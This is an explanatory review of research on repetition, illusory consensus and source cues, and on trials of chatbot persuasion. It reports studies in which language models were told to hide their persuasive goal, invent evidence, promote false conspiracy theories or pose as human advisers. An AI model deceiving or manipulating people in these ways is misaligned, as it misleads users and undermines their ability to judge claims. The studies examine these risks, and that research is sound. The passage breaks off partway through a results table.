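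More repetitions increase belief, but with diminishing returns. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. In both, people judged statements as truer the more often they were repeated. Fazio and colleagues had people encounter statements up to 16 times over two weeks, and found that further repetition added little to belief after 5 to 10 exposures. Other studies have found that too much repetition can make a statement less credible, perhaps because it starts to look like an attempt to persuade.

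Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition raised belief in claims even among people who had the relevant knowledge and among people paid for accurate answers. Repetition also made climate-sceptical claims more believable to people who endorse climate science. The effect was less reliable for extremely implausible statements.

In an experiment by Jalbert and colleagues, a warning before the first reading reduced the effect, but across the meta-analysis, warnings made no reliable difference at either stage. Information that particular statements were false reduced the effect much more, and on average people then rated the repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones. The form of this information seems to matter, because feedback and unreliable sources reduced the effect while simple labels did not, although few studies tested each form.

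Asking people to judge a claim's truth when they first read it also reduced the effect of repetition. The average effect was 0.10 in studies that did this, compared with 0.42 in studies that gave participants an unrelated task. The protection seems to wear off after about two days. Before the conversation begins, researchers testing chatbots often ask participants how strongly they believe a claim, as Akbulut and colleagues did. This may make participants less susceptible to repetition than people who meet the claim in ordinary life, so such trials could underestimate how much repetition helps a chatbot persuade.

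The effect of repetition fades slowly, if at all. It averaged 0.46 when the truth test followed immediately and 0.25 when the test came more than a week later, but the differences between delays were mostly too uncertain to establish a trend. Individual studies have found the effect after months, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*.

### One person's opinion, repeated

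Weaver and colleagues tested whether repetition also makes an opinion seem more popular. They gave 177 students comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners, all in favour of preserving open land. Students who read one comment from Jim estimated that 57% of the state's homeowners agreed. Those who read three comments from Jim estimated 66%, and those who read the same three comments from three different people estimated 72%. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded the 40 students who misremembered how many people had spoken.

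Weaver and colleagues conclude that one person who expresses an opinion three times has, on average, 90% of the influence of three people who each express it once. The 90% figure seems to come from comparing the raw estimates, since 66 is about 91% of 72. By that measure, though, a single comment from Jim has 79% of the influence of three people. It is fairer to compare how much each condition raised the estimate above its level after one comment. Jim's repetition added 9 points and the two extra people added 15, so repetition was about 60% as effective in this experiment.

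Jim's three comments used different words, and readers might reasonably think he repeated himself because he knew others agreed. Another experiment avoided both problems by showing 305 students an email from a member of an invented Belgian party. Some of them also saw two more copies at the bottom of the page, as if the email software had added them. The copies raised students' estimates of support for the member's view from 38% to 44%, even among students who knew they had read identical copies of one message.

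Students who already knew what a group thought were harder to mislead. When the researchers attributed an opinion to a Republican, repeating it did not increase estimates of how many Republicans shared it. But this resistance could disappear within minutes. Princeton students knew that most of their fellow students opposed founding professional schools, such as a law school. Those who estimated student support immediately after reading gave similar answers whether one student had argued for such schools once or three times. Among those who first spent five minutes on an unrelated article, repetition raised the estimate by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

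*Illusory Consensus Effect* (Sutton, 2025) describes a similar finding by Jalbert and Pillai that repetition raised estimates of how many other people would believe a claim and how many already knew it. A listener who overestimates the size of a majority might then join it through conformist bias. However, Weaver and colleagues did not ask participants for their own opinions. They discuss an earlier experiment by Harkins and Petty, in which students who read three arguments from one person were no more persuaded than those who read one argument. Making an opinion seem popular therefore does not necessarily persuade people to adopt it.

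### Many reports that rest on one source

Jim was visibly one person. A false consensus is harder to recognise when several people speak but all rely on the same source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested this with invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. They assigned 240 people to three groups:

- The first group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article.
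- The second group read the same articles, except that the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert.
- The third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

Compared with the third group, agreement with the optimistic forecast was 15 points higher (out of 100) in the first group and 13 points higher in the second. The 2-point difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that people ignored the shared source. The reported statistics are consistent with a true advantage of about 8 points for independent experts, which would be about half the whole effect.

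Readers might have assumed that four journalists would cite the same expert only if she was unusually good. The second experiment therefore replaced the journalists with students writing essays about a Swedish tax, and put the same six facts in every essay that supported the tax. The results were similar, with independent sources adding 12 points and a shared source adding 11. In another experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources are more believable than articles with the same source. For them, independent sources added 20 points and a shared source added 14, but the groups were too small to show whether the difference was real.

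People did discount a shared source when judging whether a bear had appeared at a school. Four articles with different witnesses raised belief by 23 points, while four with the same witness raised it by only 4 points. Readers can therefore apply the principle when they understand how the source knows. They can easily see that repeating one student's report doesn't add a second witness, but it is much less clear what a second article adds to an economist's forecast. The bear experiment also suggests that repetition alone has a limited effect here, because the group with one witness also read the claim four times. To test this for economic forecasts, another group would have to read four articles by one journalist who cites one expert.

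### When the dependence is clear

Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes replied in 2022 that people prefer independent sources, but only when the independence is strongly emphasised. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* presents this as a way to protect people from false news that comes from a single source. That works if someone honest supplies the emphasis, but a dishonest persuader could exploit the same finding by insisting that its five invented experts had never spoken to one another. Some participants also took frequent citation as a sign that the cited source was especially credible, which would make a shared source partly a prestige cue.

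A later study, *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), varied the number of reports. Participants saw fictional social media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one for the crops and one against. They then saw nine more in favour, in batches of three, and rated their agreement after each batch. Each post came from a different news outlet, but for half of the participants every favourable post cited the same expert.

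Both groups became more confident after the first batch. Confidence then kept rising with different experts, but levelled off without falling with the same expert. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, found the same pattern. Participants may have paid more attention to sources than ordinary readers do, because they rated the same claim four times. The researchers also excluded people whose later answers showed that they had misunderstood how many experts there were, who should be the easiest to fool with a false consensus.

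People also differ in how much source independence affects them. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), Alister and colleagues gave 78 American adults posts about 60 real claims. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus, but according to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% consistently gave more weight to independent sources than to shared ones.

Pillai and Fazio found no such sensitivity when they scattered the repetitions among other news. Participants saw 72 headlines, each beside a photograph of the person who had shared it. Headlines shared three times by one person received an average truth rating of 3.81, compared with 3.79 for those shared once each by three people and 3.66 for new headlines. In a further experiment, headlines from three people still had no advantage when each person worded them differently. The likely reason is that participants barely remembered who had shared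 what. On average, they thought that 1.9 people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and 2.1 the headlines that came from three. Even the third of participants with the best memory showed no difference, though their memory was still poor. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence*, a study of eyewitness memory, similarly found that misinformation from several sources had no more influence than misinformation repeated as often by one source.

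The number of sources thus seems to matter mainly when people see the sources together and have a reason to think about them. Someone who sees a claim in ten separate places may remember only that it is familiar.

### Separating four effects of hearing something again

Repeating a claim can change how true it seems, how much people like it and how popular they think it is. Repeating it in different words can also give people new reasons to believe it. An experiment can measure each of these effects with a separate question and comparison.

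| What may change | What to ask | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Judged truth | How likely is the claim to be true? | A repeated claim and a new one, with claims swapped between groups |
| Liking | How pleasant or interesting is it? | The effect of repetition on liking and its effect on judged truth |
| Estimated popularity | What percentage of people agree? | Exact copies from one known person and a single copy |
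| Number of distinct reasons | What reasons did you read? | A new argument and a paraphrase of the old one |

Experiments need a separate question about liking because people tend to like familiar things more, which is known as the mere exposure effect. If repetition raises ratings of interest and importance as much as ratings of truth, repetition may have made the claim more appealing in general. Truth and approval can also move separately, as in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023). Some researchers have put the same questions to language models that play social media users, and the results differ between models.

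The reasons a chatbot gives are harder to control. Suppose it has already said that long bed rest weakens the muscles that support the spine. It can then repeat that sentence exactly, paraphrase it by saying that these muscles waste away in bed, or give a new argument, such as that people who keep moving return to work sooner. Each reply should have the same length and come from the same speaker. Comparing the exact repetition with an unrelated reply shows the effect of familiarity. If the paraphrase persuades people more than the exact repetition does, the difference comes from the wording, perhaps because people mistake it for a second reason. The best estimate of what the extra reason adds is how much more the new argument persuades people than the paraphrase does.

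One of Weaver and colleagues' experiments lacked this control. Students read comments from employees who wanted their company to hire a chief executive from outside. Compared with one comment, three comments from one employee raised students' willingness to recommend this by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Three comments from three employees had exactly the same effect. But the comments gave different reasons, including outside experience and a fresh perspective, so the students may simply have responded to better support for the proposal.

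Measures of information density should count each fact once, even if the chatbot paraphrases it, and separately record how often the chatbot repeats it. Otherwise, a fact stated in ten ways would count as ten facts.

None of these experiments with people tested whether repetition works differently when an AI wrote the claim, and Ye and colleagues did not analyse AI authorship as a factor. Applying their average of 0.37 to a chatbot therefore assumes that the effect would be the same. People might discount a chatbot's repeated claims more than they discounted Jim's, or they might remember a claim but forget that it came from a machine.

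## AI persuasion trials and the evidence that facts do the work

Unlike the experiments on repetition, few trials of AI persuasion isolate a single cue. Most test whole conversations, in which a chatbot may argue, repeat itself, name experts and describe what most people think. Researchers who ran the largest trials conclude that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts. If so, source and frequency cues might matter less than the older experiments suggest. But the trials measured how many facts a chatbot supplied, which doesn't show how well those facts supported its case.

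### The standard trial

In a standard trial, participants rate their agreement with a claim, talk with a chatbot and then rate the claim again. Researchers randomly assign some of them to a control group that talks with a chatbot about something unrelated, because ratings can shift when people answer the same question twice. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, usually adjusted for each person's first rating.

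Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest trials of this kind and published them in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. These are the experiments with 42,000 people in the UK that Simon describes. Some people took part more than once, so there were 76,977 responses. Each participant received one of 707 political positions, such as that the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. They rated it on three scales from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and had a conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 language models. The model had instructions to win support for the position without revealing this goal. Control conversations covered topics such as dogs or e-books.

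The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved ratings by 11.8 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved ratings by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Some widely feared techniques made little difference. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points. By comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a difference that Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to changes in the later stages of training.

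### Eight ways to persuade

The researchers also randomly gave the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. The basic instruction told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The information instruction told it to lead with evidence that the user was unlikely to know. The norms instruction told it to show that other people agreed, using statistics on local support (a frequency cue) and endorsements from respected figures (a source cue). The table gives results from the third experiment, which tested only commercial models.

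| Instruction | Checkable claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the basic instruction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Mix any of the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Argue like a debater | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic instruction | 4.3 | 0 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Appeal to social norms | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Appeal to moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Listen first, then persuade | 2.4 | −3.5 |

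Across all the experiments, models moved ratings by 10.6 points with the information instruction and 8.3 with the basic one. The norms instruction did no better than the basic one. This suggests that apparent agreement is not a chatbot's strongest tool, since telling the model to emphasise it should otherwise have helped. However, the norms instruction also told the model to begin by establishing that it belonged to the user's community, which may have sounded false. Models given the basic instruction could also still mention experts or majorities.

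To measure information density, the researchers had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in all. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average count of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers compared the average number of claims under each instruction with participants' average final rating. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

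Information density also accounted for an estimated 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between versions of the chatbot, where a version is a combination of model, training, instruction and personalisation. For commercial models alone, the estimate was 75%. These percentages apply to differences between versions, not to differences between participants who talked with the same version.

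The average of 0.30 points per claim hides wide variation between comparisons. In the third experiment, models that could mix strategies made only slightly more claims than models that appealed to norms, but were 2.8 points more persuasive. Under the information instruction, Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation and the older GPT-4o about 11. At 0.30 points per claim, Grok-3 should have been about 7 points more persuasive, but the difference was only 1.4. Extra claims may matter less when a conversation already contains many. Grok-3's claims were also much less accurate.

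### Why persuasive models made more false claims

Another model with web access rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- The information instruction reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 73% to 45% for Grok-3.
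- The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's.
- In one method, a second model picked the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved ratings by 15.9 points. In those conversations, 30% of the chatbot's claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conversations.

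False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, or models might make more mistakes when they try to make more factual claims. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to invent evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. Persuasion was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that was not statistically significant. They take this as some evidence that falsehoods are a by-product of making more claims. It is a weak test, however, because the instruction to lie reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

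Results for the newer GPT-4o show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Under other instructions, the model made about 9 claims per conversation, roughly 7 of them accurate. Under the information instruction, it made about 28, roughly 17 of them accurate. The instruction therefore added about ten accurate claims and eight or nine inaccurate ones, and increased persuasion by 3.5 points. Any mixture of the two kinds of claim could have produced that increase.

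### Voters and frontier models

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues reported similar results for elections. Chatbots argued for a leading candidate in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and shifted participants' preferences. The chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. Chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

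Barring a chatbot from using facts is a useful complement to asking it for more of them, but it changes more than the evidence. The chatbot also cannot cite studies, official statistics or experts, and its answers may become vague, which people may take as a sign of ignorance.

Asking for facts does not make every model more persuasive either. In 2026, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le compared frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Information-based instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT models less so. This suggests that the persuasive effect of facts does not depend on their number alone.

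### Champion debaters and a slower AI

Human persuaders provide another comparison because they cannot write as fast as a chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in typed conversations on ten UK policies. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

The AI systems, all given the information instruction, moved ratings by about 13 points. Randomly chosen members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9, and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them, but moved ratings by only 8.3 points.

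Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second experiment. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they moved ratings by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement on their earlier performance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The researchers then slowed and shortened the AI's replies. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second. The restricted AI wrote 55 words and took 92 seconds, which roughly matched the debaters in the first experiment. The restrictions reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points and left it level with the coached debaters, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points behind them to 1.6 ahead. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

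Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a scale where each doubling counts equally, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants rarely noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

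Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. The restriction supports this, since the researchers assigned it at random, but it changed the length and speed of replies as well as the number of claims. The researchers note that long, instant replies may give people less time to think of objections. People may also take such replies as a sign of great knowledge.

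The claim count also explains the tie with the debaters less well than it first appears. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies about 4.6 claims afterwards. The restricted AI made about 12. For the AI, going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points of persuasion. If equal proportional increases in claims have equal effects, the restricted AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points. The debaters got more persuasion from each claim, perhaps because they chose better arguments or responded better to what people wrote.

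The advantage extended to behaviour. In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI had instructions to describe what a donation achieves, so it again persuaded people by giving them information.

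### Whether this is good news for human reason

The psychologist Tom Stafford reads findings like these as good news for human reason. The trials suggest that people change their minds when given relevant evidence, even on political questions. Many people had feared that AI would instead persuade by exploiting psychological weaknesses or tailoring messages to each personality. But telling the AI to appeal to social norms or moral values worked no better than simply telling it to persuade, and giving it personal data hardly helped.

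This reading correctly describes what the most successful chatbots did. But people responded reasonably only if good evidence changed their views more than bad evidence did. A direct way to test this is to have the same chatbot argue both for and against false claims.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft. The researchers then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

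The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory started at about 55 out of 100, then rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model debunked it. The results were almost the same with the standard GPT-4o, which the researchers allowed to lie. Belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. People who began equally unsure therefore ended about 25 points apart, depending on whether they were randomly assigned to hear the theory promoted or debunked. The study had no control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who discussed an unrelated topic.

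Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, at 4.1 versus 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. If audience reactions defined argument quality, as they did in the Missouri experiment, the arguments for the conspiracy theories would count as better.

In the third study, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but promotion raised belief by only 4.6. When the model promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%.

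Conversations contained about as many checkable claims about the theory in the third study (12.0 on average) as in the second (12.6). Promotion still lost almost two thirds of its effect, so either the content of the claims or something that changed with it, such as how firmly the model argued, must have mattered. However, the averages combine promoting and debunking conversations, and the comparison is between separately recruited groups. Randomly assigning participants to the truthful or the unrestricted model within one study would give stronger evidence.

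These results support part of Stafford's reading. People seem to respond to what the evidence would show if it were true, and when a chatbot could no longer invent evidence, it had a weaker case and persuaded less. People are vulnerable when they decide whether to accept the evidence. Someone who hears that a laboratory found mind-altering chemicals in aircraft trails is right to take the chemtrail theory more seriously if the report is reliable. She usually can't check the report during the conversation, so she has to decide whether to trust the chatbot, and to that extent the unchecked fact persuades her through a source cue.

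Costello and colleagues also found some advantages for the truth. Debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more in the first study, compared with 7% for promotion. A later conversation in which the model corrected its own falsehoods brought belief below its starting level. Debunking also changed the practice social media posts participants wrote, while promotion had little effect on them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

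The conspiracy results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that permission to lie did not help Llama persuade people. One explanation is that a chatbot can find real evidence on either side of most policy questions, so making up evidence adds little. There is much less real evidence that the moon landing was faked. If this explanation is right, permission to lie should matter most where the evidence is most one-sided, which is also where people who are persuaded would end up furthest from the truth.

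### Truthful and deceptive persuasion with paid answers

Quiz questions have known answers, which makes it easier to judge whether persuasion helped or harmed people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers while a human or an AI tried to steer them towards a right or wrong one. The human persuaders also had a financial incentive to succeed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers, raising participants' accuracy in the first case and lowering it in the second. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers.

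Liu and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded partly because they expressed more conviction than people did, and confident language can act as a source cue. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, although it also hedged less. Adjusting for these words did not reduce the AI's advantage. Conviction may matter more in a quiz, where a speaker can offer few facts about an obscure question, than in a policy discussion. Neither study randomly assigned the level of conviction, so neither can show how much it contributes.

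### Why a count of facts is not a measure of argument quality

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient, "A Swedish university followed 1,840 people with back pain, and those who kept moving returned to work 38% sooner." This is a good reason to keep moving only if the study exists, and we invented this one for the example. The sentence contains the same number of checkable claims either way. The exact figures and the mention of a university may also make the chatbot seem well informed, so the patient may trust its next statement more.

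Information density therefore cannot separate arguments from cues, because it counts checkable claims, including cues such as "Most doctors recommend exercise." When the model was instructed to use norms, by citing endorsements and statistics on public support, it made nearly three times as many claims as it did under the basic instruction. The most successful strategy in the largest trial was the instruction to give facts, but that instruction also included citing "specific studies and expert opinions" and presenting information authoritatively, so in effect it combined evidence with source cues.

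The number of claims can be a cue. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why it predicts persuasion in their 2026 experiments. Each claim might add a little support, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Petty and colleagues raised the last possibility decades earlier, in their objection to Chaiken's experiment. All three reasons predict that more claims persuade more people, although only the first two involve the content of the claims.

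Asking participants doesn't resolve this, because people can feel that they have learned a lot from false claims. In the 2025 trials, instructions that made people feel they had learned more also tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.90. In the 2026 experiments, restricting the AI lowered ratings of how much people had learned and how strong its arguments were by about 12 points each, about twice the drop in ratings of enjoyment. But in the same experiments, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

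Psychologists expect beliefs that people form through careful thought to last longer than beliefs that rest on cues, so how long the effects last is weak evidence of how the persuasion worked. Five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, so there is no sign that the AI's persuasion relied unusually heavily on cues. However, this comparison is very uncertain because the humans' remaining effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to 1.9 points.

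A persuader can exploit a listener with accurate claims by choosing only those that support one side. The truthful version of GPT-4o still raised belief in mostly false conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. A persuader who asks fifty people and reports only the five who agree misleads in the same way. If a chatbot can find a dozen facts for whichever side it is given, those facts are little evidence that the side is right. The listener needs to know what the chatbot left out, and in the 2025 trials the models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

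Random assignment supports some of the conclusions from these trials better than others.

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | What else could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive and unrelated conversation | Yes | Any part of the persuasive conversation |
| Information and basic instruction | Yes | Expert citations, authoritative tone, length |
| Norms and basic instruction | Yes | Claims to share the user's community |
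| Unrestricted and restricted AI | Yes | Length, speed, time to think of objections |
| Promoting and debunking a conspiracy theory | Yes | How much of the case was new to participants |
| Unrestricted and truthful promotion | No, separate studies | Differences between the groups, more cautious wording |
| More and fewer claims | No | Anything that varies with the number of claims |
| Accurate and inaccurate claims | No | Topic, model and relevance of the claims |

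The researchers randomly assigned the instructions that changed how many claims the chatbot made, so the comparison of more and fewer claims is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation. But it would isolate the effect of the number of claims only if the instructions affected persuasion in no other way, and they plainly also changed the kind of claims, the tone and the use of experts. The trials therefore give good evidence that telling a chatbot to supply information usually makes it more persuasive, but much weaker evidence that people are responding to the support which that information provides. The trials also did not vary whether the chatbot appeared to be an expert or a machine, so they did not test the effect of participants' beliefs about who was speaking.

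## Trials that change who the persuader appears to be

Researchers can easily randomize what people believe about the speaker. They can show everyone the same text and vary the named author, or let everyone talk with the same chatbot and vary how it is described to them. A fixed text keeps the arguments identical. A conversation is closer to ordinary use, but a chatbot replies to what people write, so people who treat it differently also read different arguments.

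### The same text with different authors

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, varied the stated author of a message while keeping its text the same. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans a message of about 100 words, written by GPT-4o, on one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some participants read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others read that it came from a policy expert with the same training, and the rest received no information about the author.

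Support for the policy rose by 9.4 points out of 100 with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label. The three groups rated the message as about equally accurate. Participants had noticed the labels, and 95% of the AI group and 89% of the human group believed them.

The differences are small, but a modest effect remains possible. The message did 0.1 points better with the AI label than with no label (95% interval from 1.7 worse to 2.0 better), and 1.0 point worse than with the human label (2.9 worse to 0.8 better). If the true difference from the human label were 2.9 points, the AI label would reduce the message's effect by more than a quarter. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, adds that the answers date from 2024 and that attitudes to AI may have changed since.

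Some earlier research had found a clear penalty for AI authorship, but much of it measured what people thought of a text rather than what they believed after reading it. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) showed 199 people in the UK a dialogue in which Diane shows Robert a post about an invented stomach drug. Participants guessed how likely Robert was to take it. The average guess was 56 out of 100 when the post was AI-generated and 71 when an average citizen had written it. But participants were guessing about Robert, and people may expect others to distrust AI more than they do themselves. In another experiment, described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people rated a source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

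### The same chatbot, described as a person

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested the effect of the label in conversation. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and had GPT-4o argue against it. Some participants read that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. Neither the label nor instructing the model to write more like a human made a significant difference.

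The researchers report that the data favour a model with no effect of label or style by about 518,000 to 1. That figure covers six possible effects, including interactions, and would be about 9 to 1 for each if the evidence were spread evenly. The result also depends on how well the deception worked. In the "expert" group, only 45% wrote comments showing they thought their partner was human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. The "expert" label also suggests that the partner is competent as well as human. If people distrusted humans who argued with them but respected experts, the two reactions could have cancelled out.

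Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a more elaborate deception and got a different result. They recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a conspiracy theory that each of them held. In one group, Claude appeared as an AI. In another, it appeared as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, with a backstory, delayed replies, occasional spelling mistakes and office hours. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and by 13 with the human one. The researchers had predicted a larger drop with the AI label, reasoning that people feel less threatened when a machine corrects them.

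However, Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group. People who see through a deception are probably harder to persuade, and the AI group had no matching exclusion. Keeping those 87 would have reduced the 5.9-point difference to about 4 points if they had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, and to less than 2 points if they had not changed their minds at all. The researchers found no difference in age, education or initial belief between the people they kept and those they excluded, but those don't measure gullibility.

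Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. They gave these ratings after the conversation, though, so being persuaded may have made a partner seem neutral.

### Arguing back

A label can also change how people behave during a conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some participants were told that their partner was an AI, and others that it was another participant. In both cases, the partner was a language model that argued against the participant's initial view. Participants who were told they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

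In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded, and so saw little point in trying to change its mind.

This is a source effect because the researchers changed only who seemed to be speaking, but it need not depend on trust in the speaker. Even if the AI seemed no better informed than a person, the label could work by making a reply seem pointless. Someone who replies "I sleep badly after evening workouts" gives herself a reason to keep her view, which she would miss if she saw no point in replying. Whether a chatbot can change its mind has no bearing on when people should exercise, so any change in belief produced this way is more than the label's information justifies, even though the AI label was true.

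The last step, from arguing less to believing more, is less certain than the label's effect. Researchers assigned the label at random, but participants chose how much to argue, and those already being persuaded would object less. Telling randomly chosen participants to raise objections would test that step directly.

People argue back more when they have a reason to distrust the AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, beside a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points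 on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw no warning, but by only 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who did. The warned participants also wrote and argued more. The model was instructed to be truthful, so in this case the warning made a correction less effective.

These results suggest one reason why labels might matter in conversation but not when people only read a message. Readers in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment could not reply, so the label could not change how much they argued. Yet the direction of the effect in conversation is unsettled. The AI label increased persuasion on exercise, made no clear difference on general conspiracy theories and reduced persuasion on COVID-19. On COVID-19, Ballot and colleagues found no clear difference in how much people reported arguing back in their heads.

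Experiments that only ask people what they think their partner is cannot show whether that belief affects how much they are persuaded. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes debates in which people who believed their opponent was an AI changed their opinions more. But a well-informed opponent could both persuade people and seem to them like a machine.

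### An adviser's track record

People who use the same chatbot every day may care less about its label than about how often it has been right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied this record in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions with known answers about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether all the planets in the solar system would fit between the Earth and the Moon. They also rated their confidence, discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again.

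The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. It was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the percentage of participants who then adopted its answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
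|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, participants unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, participants unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
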